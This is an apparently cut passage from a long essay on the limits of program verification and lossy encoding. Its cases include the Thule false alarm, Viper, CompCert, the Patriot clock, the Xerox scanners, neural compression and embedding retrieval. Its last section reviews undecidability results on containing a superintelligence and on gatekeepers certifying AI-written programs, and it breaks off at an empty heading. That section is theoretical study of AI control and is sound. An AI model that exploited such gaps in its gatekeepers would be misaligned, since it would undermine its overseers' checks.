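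Opinion on the article remains divided. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis was editing a collection of classic papers, a colleague wanted the article left out for its polemical overreach. Lewis included it. In 2021 De Millo and Lipton discussed it in an online debate moderated by Lewis, but all three agreed with each other, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

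### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

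Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, discussed this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He used it to explain what a proof of correctness leaves out. He argued that designers start from a model of the world, which keeps some features and ignores the rest, and write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world. Even if someone had proved the Thule program correct, the false alarm would probably have happened, because people who hadn't thought of the moon would not have mentioned it in the specification.

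Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree, though both could be wrong. Suppose a program has to split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets this requirement, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. Even with that condition added, the program may still answer −1 and −14.

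The answer "1 and 14" is easily seen to be useless, but the officers in 1960 could detect their error only because they had information that the computer lacked, such as where Khrushchev was. A radar echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile 3,000 kilometres away takes a fiftieth of a second. But when a radar sends several pulses a second, a late echo of one pulse can look like a prompt echo of another. If the program receives only the apparent distance, the moon and a missile can produce the same record, and no proof about the program will enable it to distinguish them.

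Smith argued that simulations can't show whether a model fits the world either, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. People can test a model against the world only by using the system in real conditions, which for the planned "Star Wars" missile defence would have required a nuclear attack. That system would also have needed at least ten million lines of code, while the largest programs anyone could prove correct had several hundred lines.

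Peter Ladkin, a specialist in aviation safety and computing, replied in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) that Smith had generalised too far. A system that controls a patient's drugs needs a simplified model of the patient, which may be inaccurate. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers needs no such model because its subject is mathematics, so its designers can state the requirement exactly and prove that the program meets it. They can even allow for broken hardware, by proving that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. Ladkin added that if we could examine the world only through models, we could not tell a good model from a bad one.

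Ladkin is right that Smith's objection does not apply to some programs. He also accepted that requirements are the weak point of many others, including the missile-warning system. Automated judgement mostly concerns people and events, so Smith's objection usually applies to it.

### Abstract programs and physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing in *Program verification* that no proof could guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. An algorithm is an abstract object, so one can prove things about it, as one can about a triangle. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and we can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. For example, a payroll program that has been proved to add correctly can still fail if the chip overheats.

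The article drew many letters, some of which called it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. Barwise picked out the better replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter much. They wrote that anyone who denies we can learn about the gate from its description must also deny that physical science is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They thought that advocates of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program works, when it is only evidence that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

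The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics to the world. Engineers have good reason to trust their models of computers, since they build the machines themselves. Barwise worried more about models of the computer's surroundings and users. He wrote that many "bugs" occur because designers failed to anticipate a situation or a way of using the program, and that modelling human psychology is much harder than modelling a chip.

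Part of the dispute concerned a sentence in which Hoare had called programming an exact science. Barwise quoted it without the words "in any given environment", and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in to correct him. Hoare's claim sounds more modest with those words restored. But Barwise replied that "environment" might mean either the physical machine or a mathematical description of it, so the original ambiguity remained.

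Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that program verification is always impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, such as "it prints 5 or it doesn't", the proof takes one step and holds for any program on any hardware. This argument doesn't show that a program can be verified against a specification that rules out errors such as a wrong payslip.

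Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, gives a more useful answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He observes that Newton's laws are also mathematical statements about an idealised world, and they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. This seems right, because the argument shows that a proof cannot provide certainty about a machine, which most of Fetzer's critics accepted, but not that a proved program fails as often as an unproved one.

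In 1996 Fetzer turned to the policy implications in *Computer Reliability and Public Policy*, which starts from how much mental work business, transport, government and the armed forces had handed over to computers. If his earlier argument is correct, a government that buys a computer system should ask for evidence of how it performs in use, even when the supplier has a proof. One can accept that advice without agreeing that verification is impossible.

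### The Viper microprocessor

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had worked on the proofs for the Viper microprocessor, made a narrower criticism. Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed Viper for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) explains how little the word "verified" meant when suppliers applied it to the chip.

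The designers had described Viper at several levels. The most abstract description gave the effect of each instruction on the chip's memory and registers. The "major state" description broke each instruction into a sequence of events. The "block model" showed units such as the arithmetic unit, and the most detailed description covered individual logic gates. Cohn proved that the major state description agrees with the most abstract one. However, both represented the arithmetic unit by the same symbol without describing how it worked, so the proof did not show that Viper could add. For the block model, Cohn used several million steps of inference to work out the effect of every instruction, but did not finish comparing the results with the most abstract description. The most abstract description did not mention resetting the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting worked. As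 far as Cohn knew, nobody had formally proved anything about the gates.

Cohn found small errors in the two most abstract descriptions. The finished chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from other documents. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines while turning a diagram into logic, and deduced plausible results from the faulty description before noticing the mistake by chance. The proof system could not have detected it, because every step followed correctly from the faulty description.

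Meanwhile an advertisement for Viper promised customers "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. Cohn replied that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or about what its designers had in mind, only about descriptions of them. This resembles Fetzer's point, but Cohn concluded that verification is valuable and that suppliers should state which descriptions they compared and what they assumed. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had marketed Viper, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims made for the chip, but the company went into liquidation before the case came to court.

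### What verified software achieved

In 1996 Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof. His answer included careful management, testing and programs that check themselves as they run. Verification was still rare, but over the next fifteen years researchers proved some substantial programs correct.

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria. Compiler errors are hard to notice because the programmer's code is correct and only the translation is wrong. Leroy's team proved that any translation CompCert produces behaves as the original program allows, and a computer checked the proof.

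In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published a test of CompCert and other C compilers. Their tool generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested other than CompCert silently mistranslated some valid programs. Earlier versions of CompCert did too, because of errors in a part that the proof did not cover. They found no such errors in the version under development in early 2011, after about six years of processor time.

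They did find one fault that illustrates Smith's argument. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space the processor provides. The proof was valid, but the mathematical description of the processor omitted this limit. The mistake was noticed because the program that converts the compiler's output into its final form rejected these instructions.

A second success is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, compared with 67 in De Millo and colleagues' imaginary example. Klein told Paulson that his team still tests seL4. The tests check parts that the proof assumes are correct, versions it doesn't cover, running times, and whether the system's commands do what users intended.

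Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, concludes from CompCert and seL4 that De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic, but were right to doubt that methods for toy programs would carry over easily to real ones. The Utah results support the first conclusion, but they come from testing one compiler on randomly generated programs. They do not show how much proof would improve software whose purpose is harder to specify, such as a program that decides grants.

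### A billion hours without a failure

Proofs can't guarantee that a model fits the world, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 that the most dangerous systems can't be run for long enough to establish their reliability either. Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is 114,000 years.

Even that would not be long enough. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, engineers need a test so long that a worse system would have at most a 5% chance of passing it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, or about three billion hours. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once. If the system fails and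 the engineers repair it, they have a new program and must start the test again.

By contrast, they could demonstrate a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours with ten computers in about four months. The difficulty comes from the required reliability standard, which is about 100,000 times as strict as this one.

Using several programs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system takes a majority vote. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about three times in ten billion hours. But in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. To confirm that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would again need billions of hours of testing.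 They could run a simulator faster than real time, but then the result would depend on how well the simulator represents the world.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs that would arise once in a billion hours. It cannot establish the aircraft's failure rate, which also depends on the hardware and on events that nobody thought to specify.

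### Why no method works for every program

Symons and Horner (2019) bring several of these difficulties together in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*. They ask whether a single method could determine if any given program meets any given specification. They acknowledge that probably nobody working on verification expects to find such a method.

Symons and Horner's first argument rests on undecidability. A specification may require that a program eventually stop, so a fully general method would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Engineers can often avoid the difficult cases, so Symons and Horner next consider whether testing would then be enough.

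Symons and Horner base their argument against testing on the number of paths through a program. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way choice every ten lines has 100 choices and up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. At one test a second, trying them all would take about three trillion times the age of the universe, somewhat less than Symons and Horner estimate. Even if each test took only as long as light takes to travel a metre, the testing would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. The problem is intractability, because the number of paths is finite. A home thermostat with ten choices has at most 1,024 paths, and Symons and Horner accept that engineers can check systems of that size completely.

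The argument shows that testing cannot establish that a large program is free of errors, but random testing can still put an upper bound on its error rate. Suppose an office checks 3,000 randomly chosen grant decisions by hand and finds no mistakes. It can be 95% confident that the program gets fewer than one in 1,000 such cases wrong, however many paths the program has. Symons and Horner object that software errors need not follow any probability distribution. That is a good reason not to extend the figure to next year's applicants, who may differ. But the figure holds for the applications the office sampled from, because the random selection supplies the probabilities.

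Symons and Horner offer a further argument that they say would hold even if the halting problem were solvable. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, the usual axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many different interpretations. They argue that a verifier would have to check a program that does arithmetic against each one separately, which would take forever. This seems mistaken, because a valid proof from a set of axioms holds in every interpretation of those axioms, so one finite proof can cover them all. Their conclusion that no method works for every program is correct, but the undecidability of the halting problem already establishes it.

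## 1991 to 2025: encoding errors that users did not see

A program that has been proved to meet its specification can still give a wrong answer if its input has lost a fact it needs. Engineers choose encodings to save memory, storage or time, and the people who rely on the output often don't know what the encoding left out. A missile battery, a family of office scanners, a new kind of image file and a common method of text search have all produced errors that looked like normal output.

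### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot anti-missile weapons protecting the Dhahran air base did not fire. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, attributed the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

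When a Patriot's radar detects what may be a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next scans. It then examines only the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since the computer had last started, and the program multiplied this whole number by 0.1 to get seconds.

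One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100…, with 0011 repeating forever. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so the program cut the number off, which made it about 0.000000095 too small. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a set of course notes, calculates the resulting clock error after 100 hours. The clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second in that time, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO's figures show how the error grew.

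| Hours of continuous operation | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply that a Scud travels at 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either distance is well over the roughly 137 metres at which a Patriot loses its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

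The rounding doesn't fully explain the failure, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a few months later in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, which hardly matters. Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate conversion during the Gulf conflict, to help the system cope with fast missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a rough time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34 seconds in the answer. If the program had used the rough conversion for both times, nearly all of that error would have cancelled out.

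The battery's crew had little chance of noticing the error. If a missile was outside the range gate, the computer had nothing to track, just as if the sky were empty. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, enough to lose the target, after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long.

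The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. A crew that knew the limit could have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents reported by The Seattle Times (1991), a tape with the correction had arrived in Saudi Arabia two days earlier.

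A better encoding of time would have prevented the tracking error without new hardware. For example, the program could have subtracted one whole-number clock reading from the other before converting the result to seconds. It is less certain that this would have saved the soldiers, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Xerox scanners

On 24 July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel examined a construction plan scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that scans, copies and prints. The scan gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room next to it as 14. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, a figure of 21.11 on the original had become 14.13. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the machine was supposed to store a picture of the page without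 interpreting the numbers.

Kriesel's main account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, explains the cause. The machines stored pages in a format called JBIG2, which can save space by exploiting the fact that printed characters repeat:

1. Cut the page into small patches, such as single characters.
2. Group the patches that look alike.
3. Store one patch from each group, together with the positions of all the others.
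4. To display the page, paste the stored patch into each of those positions.

A page with 300 sixes then needs only one picture of a 6. But in small type a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few pixels, and if the program puts them in the same group, one replaces the other. The lossless version of the method avoids this by also storing the differences between each original patch and its replacement. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out this step.

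The wrong digits looked perfect because they were copies of digits printed elsewhere on the page. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85, and the error was noticed because the figures in such tables normally increase from one line to the next. Scanning the page twice was not a reliable check, because although one of Kriesel's machines made different mistakes on each of three runs, another made the same ones every time.

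Kriesel told Xerox the next day, but its support staff had never heard of the problem. He published his findings about a week later. Xerox then explained that the problem was a known side effect of strong compression. Francis Tse, a principal engineer at the company, pointed to a warning in the machine's web settings that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". The warning appeared beside the strongest compression setting, which Xerox had named "normal". Tse advised customers to use the factory setting, "higher". The warning was a weak defence, because an office worker at the scanner would not see it in the administrator's settings, and few people would expect a setting called "normal" to be one that might change numbers.

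On 7 August the Xerox vice president Rick Dastin went further in *Update on Scanning Issue*, assuring customers that they would not see the problem with the factory settings. Two days later Kriesel produced false 8s with the "higher" setting and a finer resolution than Xerox required. In *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* he describes groups of digits on the scan that seemed identical, pixel for pixel. The scanned sheet had small blemishes, so separate pictures of the same digit should have differed slightly. Tse repeated the test and got the same result. On 11 August Dastin acknowledged that a software bug could cause substitutions at every setting. Kriesel writes that the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Later that month Xerox began to release a patch that removed pattern matching.

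Xerox and Kriesel never agreed on how common the errors were. In a Q&A, Xerox (2013) described them as unlikely except in "stress documents", such as pages with small type or stray specks, or pages already scanned several times. Kriesel replied that the 6s his machines had changed were small but perfectly readable. Neither had measured an error rate in ordinary offices, so nobody knows how many wrong numbers are in people's files.

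Someone who still has the paper original can compare it with the scan. Otherwise the only clues come from context, such as a large room labelled with a small area. A reader of Kriesel's blog found that a higher quality setting made some characters harder to read but greatly reduced substitutions. Kriesel's *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* describes this as an improvement because a user who sees an illegible character will scan the page again.

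If the paper original no longer exists, even scans without mistakes are affected. Kriesel argues that nobody can prove what was printed wherever the machine reused a patch, so such scans have no legal value. This is his own reading of the law, and admittedly an amateur one. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives. The format's lossless mode would also have prevented the substitutions, but it produces larger files.

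### Neural image compression

Ordinary JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block only roughly, so a heavily compressed picture is visibly blurred or blocky. Neural compression replaces most of this procedure with neural networks. An encoder network turns the picture into numbers and rounds them, and a decoder network generates a new picture from the rounded numbers. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) gives the usual training goal as minimising D + λR, where D is the distortion, R is the file size and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer systems also train the decoder to produce pictures that look realistic, which encourages it to make up plausible detail.

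For *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024), Nora Hofer and Rainer Böhme of the University of Innsbruck inspected 552 images by eye after compression with five neural systems. They were looking for "miscompressions", changes that would lead a person to describe part of the picture differently, and found some with every system. A row of digits changed from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664, and an 8 on a camera lens became a 6. People disappeared from a park, a car's brake lights went out, and a church tower lost its cross. Green arrows on a set of traffic lights became round green lights, which usually mean that drivers may go in any direction.

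Hofer and Böhme also saved the row of digits as a JPEG file of almost the same size as the neural version, 158 kilobytes against 159. The digits in the JPEG were hard to read, and the visible damage would discourage anyone from relying on them. In the neural version they were clear but wrong, and Google's text-recognition software read the same wrong numbers as the human observers did. Another system, which used a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, was more likely to destroy text visibly, so readers could tell that something was wrong.

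Most miscompressions affected small details, often well under 1% of the picture, but such details can be important. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, police identified a suspect from an area covering 0.2% of a bystander's photo.

These examples show that miscompressions occur but not how often. In *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, Hofer and Böhme (2025) came closer to measuring their frequency. They compressed 1,563 pictures with a selection from six systems, producing 12,504 compressed images. One of the systems was a version of JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025. Over ten months, three trained people compared compressed images with the originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions, more than one per image on average.

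That figure is not an error rate for holiday photos, because the researchers had first removed 912 pictures that lacked people, signs, buildings and other details likely to go wrong. The three people also often disagreed. When all three examined the same 50 images, they agreed that 24% contained a miscompression and that 34% did not. The share of faulty images in this trial therefore ranged from 24%, if all three had to agree, to 66%, if one person's judgement was enough.

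The errors may also affect some groups more than others. According to Hofer and Böhme, *Gone With the Bits* found that neural compression tended to make African American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces mostly kept their features.

People who receive a compressed photo usually have no original to compare it with, and those who do can mistake a compression error for deliberate editing. In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) showed 115 people original pictures beside compressed versions. Miscompressed versions made people more inclined to suspect deliberate editing, and less inclined to suspect accidental distortion, than other compressed versions of the same scenes did. JPEG damage had the opposite effect. If compression removed a few protesters from a photo sent to a newspaper, the photographer could therefore be accused of tampering.

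Larger files would reduce these errors, but file size is not the only cause. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024) describes a search for distortions that appear after neural compression but are absent or less noticeable after conventional compression. Hofer and Böhme suggest adding a detector to the encoder, which could then use more bits for the areas at risk. Detection is much easier there than from the finished picture alone, because the encoder still has the original.

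### Searching text with vectors

Many search systems now compare meanings instead of words. A neural network turns each document and the user's query into embeddings, which are vectors of d numbers. The system scores each document by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the query's, and returns the k highest-scoring documents. Search is fast because the system can compute the document vectors in advance. The encoding is lossy because a page of text and a single sentence both become d numbers.

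Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a system needs if users might want any possible set of k documents. All vectors have length 1, and each wanted document must score higher than each unwanted one by at least 2γ. The margin matters because tiny differences in score disappear when a system rounds its vectors to save space. If there are n documents, then

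C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof limits the number of retrievable sets by counting how many query vectors can fit in the space. If two queries should return different sets, some document i belongs only to the first set and some document j only to the second. The first query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second must score j above i by 2γ. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one. The number of queries, and therefore of retrievable sets, is at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ. A similar counting argument shows that three bits cannot give ten digits different codes.

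With a margin of γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the right-hand side is 11ᵈ. A hundred documents have 4,950 possible pairs, so four dimensions might be enough. To be able to return any set of 100 documents from a million, a system needs at least 425 dimensions. For any set of 1,000 documents from ten million, it needs at least 4,257 dimensions. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096, and web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

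The result depends on the margin. Without it, a construction from 1985 shows that about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but it needs numbers of unlimited precision. The theorem also covers every possible set, including sets no one would ever ask for. Weller and colleagues argue that users are asking for stranger combinations than they used to, such as "novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". That is true, but users still ask for far fewer combinations than every set of 1,000 documents.

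Practical systems need more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. To find out how many more, Weller and colleagues used a computer to adjust the vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents could be retrieved. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the theoretical minimum of four. Extending the trend from these small experiments suggests that 4,096 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 250 million documents. A real system would do worse, because it has to compute its vectors from text without knowing the queries in advance.

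### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT, which is easy for a person. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give every query a different one.

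On the full test, leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results. On a small version containing only the 46 relevant documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its first two results. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, so unfamiliar material was not the main reason for the low scores.

Other methods did much better. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score on the full test, but it depends on exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in the small version, its score fell by almost 90%. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. Reading everything is too slow for a large collection, but a system can use embeddings to make a shortlist for a language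 model to read.

LIMIT is a weak illustration of the theorem. When the computer adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) supports that reading by proving that the number of dimensions the best possible embeddings need grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, whose minimum for sets of 100 rises by only about 96 dimensions each time the collection grows tenfold.

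The difficulty seems to lie more in training. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that embedding models often perform far below what the positions of their document vectors would allow, on realistic tests as well as on LIMIT. Suitable query vectors exist, but the network that turns queries into vectors doesn't produce them. The paper also proves that learning to produce them is, in some cases, intractable for a broad class of training methods.

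The number of vectors used to encode a document can still matter. Systems that store several per document, often one for each word or part of a word, did better on LIMIT. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) describes a family of search problems for which single vectors need exponential size, while sets of vectors need only polynomial size. It also introduces ANDOR, a test built from these problems. Single-vector models did poorly on ANDOR and gained little from further training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. ANDOR is therefore better evidence than LIMIT that a single vector can be too small for the task.

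Users can often recognise an irrelevant result by reading it, but the results do not show them that a relevant document is missing. Someone who searches a company's records for earlier complaints about a product and finds two will not know that the system missed a third. A keyword search or a program that reads every record could find it, but the user has no reason to try either.

### Limits of the encoding and choices of the designer

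The Patriot's rounding caused no collisions. Every clock reading still gave a different time in seconds, and the error at any moment was predictable, so new software could correct it on the same 24-bit hardware. The failure at Dhahran was therefore a bug, even though it involved rounding.

The Xerox scans contained collisions. Once a machine had stored the same image for a 6 and an 8, the accuracy ceiling applied to anyone who had only the file, except where context helped them tell the digits apart. Scanning did not require this loss. Xerox's software update avoided it, and the lossless version of the compression method would too.

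The errors of neural compression are harder to classify. When a digit in the finished picture is wrong, the file may have lost the right one, or the decoder may have misused the information it received. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) shows that clearly different pictures can be altered to produce identical compressed files. But those collisions came from deliberate attacks, and Hofer and Böhme's counts for ordinary pictures do not separate lost information from bad decoding. A better decoder might repair some of the errors in existing files. Correcting the rest would require encoding the original picture again with a different encoder.

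The theorem makes some errors unavoidable for any text search system that has too few dimensions and must be able to return every possible set of documents with a clear margin. It does not account for most of the failures on LIMIT, since a dozen well-chosen numbers per document would have been enough for the small version. Even when a vector has lost information, a search company normally keeps the documents, so another program can still read them. An office that scanned its building plans on an affected machine and then threw away the paper cannot go back to the originals.

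## 2021 to 2026: certifying an AI system before it runs

Unlike an office that has thrown away its paper originals, someone who checks a program before running it can have all the relevant facts, because the program's complete text determines what it will do on every input. Undecidability can still prevent them from answering a question about its behaviour. In the 2020s several papers applied this limit to AI systems, and some concluded that nobody can ever guarantee that an advanced AI is safe. Most of the papers' theorems are sound, but they support narrower conclusions.

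### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, would harm people. They used the same kind of reduction that proves Rice's theorem. A program that runs another program in isolation and then does something harmful causes harm exactly when the other program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

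The proof works for any act, including printing a rude word, so it isn't specific to AI. To connect it with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run every possible program. A month later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers need to verify only one particular system, and they can design it so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

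CSER is right about this, but its reply is less reassuring when an AI system writes new programs and submits them to be run, since nobody has designed those programs to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues also write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate. That doesn't follow from their theorem, because a checker can avoid errors by abstaining.

### Three rules for a gatekeeper

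Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies this situation. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper, which is itself a program, must decide from the text of each one whether it may run. The assistant can use any general-purpose language, and nothing limits how long its programs run or how much memory they use. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

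- **Safety:** on a given input, the program never performs a forbidden act, such as opening a safe.
- **Confidentiality:** the program publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Differences in timing do not count.
- **Response:** the program eventually returns a valid answer to every request.

The gatekeeper must support every verdict with a certificate. It can therefore recognise all the programs that obey a rule only if obeying the rule is confirmable, and the same holds for breaking it.

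| Rule | Is breaking it confirmable? | Is obeying it confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes, by running the program until it performs the act | No, because the act may come at the next step |
| Confidentiality | No, because output missing from one run may still arrive | No, because outputs that agree so far may differ later |
| Response | No, because a late answer may still come | No, because the next request may go unanswered |

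The safety result uses the reduction from halting to harm. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A gatekeeper that certified this program would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem.

A breach of confidentiality is easy to confirm when a program publishes 3 with one secret and 5 in the same position with the other, because the outputs differ. It is harder to confirm when one run publishes nothing. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if it receives the first secret, but if it receives the second, it runs another program M and publishes 0 only if M halts. This program breaches confidentiality exactly when M runs forever, and no general method can confirm that a program runs forever.

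Two similar programs prove the result for response. Whatever the request, the first runs M and answers only if M halts, so it breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever. When the second receives request number n, it runs M for n steps and answers unless M has halted by then, so it obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a property of visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a computer can generate a list of finite records that each establish the property, whatever the program does next. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is such a property, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to use confirmable properties where they can, but this advice has limited use because a program that has published its statement may still open the safe.

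Every reliable gatekeeper fails to certify infinitely many programs that never open the safe, and one of them is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper. This program searches for a certificate that the gatekeeper would accept as proof that the program never opens the safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable gatekeeper accepts no such certificate, because it would then be certifying a program that opens the safe. The program therefore searches forever and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple gatekeepers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its gatekeeper, and none was certified.

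### What a time limit changes

Operators normally limit how long a submitted program may run. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and see whether it does anything forbidden. This makes all three rules decidable, although the response rule also requires a limit on the number of requests.

Checking a program can still take about as long as running it. Pérez-Acle adapts the proof of the 1965 time hierarchy theorem to show that a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes use nearly all of the step limit T, up to a constant factor. The program that forces this can be short because it only has to contain the number T, and a limit of a billion steps takes 30 bits to write down. Similarly, a gatekeeper that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs about m bits itself.

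A quick inspection of a program's text therefore cannot fully replace a trial run. An inspection that is always faster than the run must be wrong or abstain on some programs. The theorem does not cover average times, so a gatekeeper may still be able to judge most programs quickly.

### The guarantee that remains

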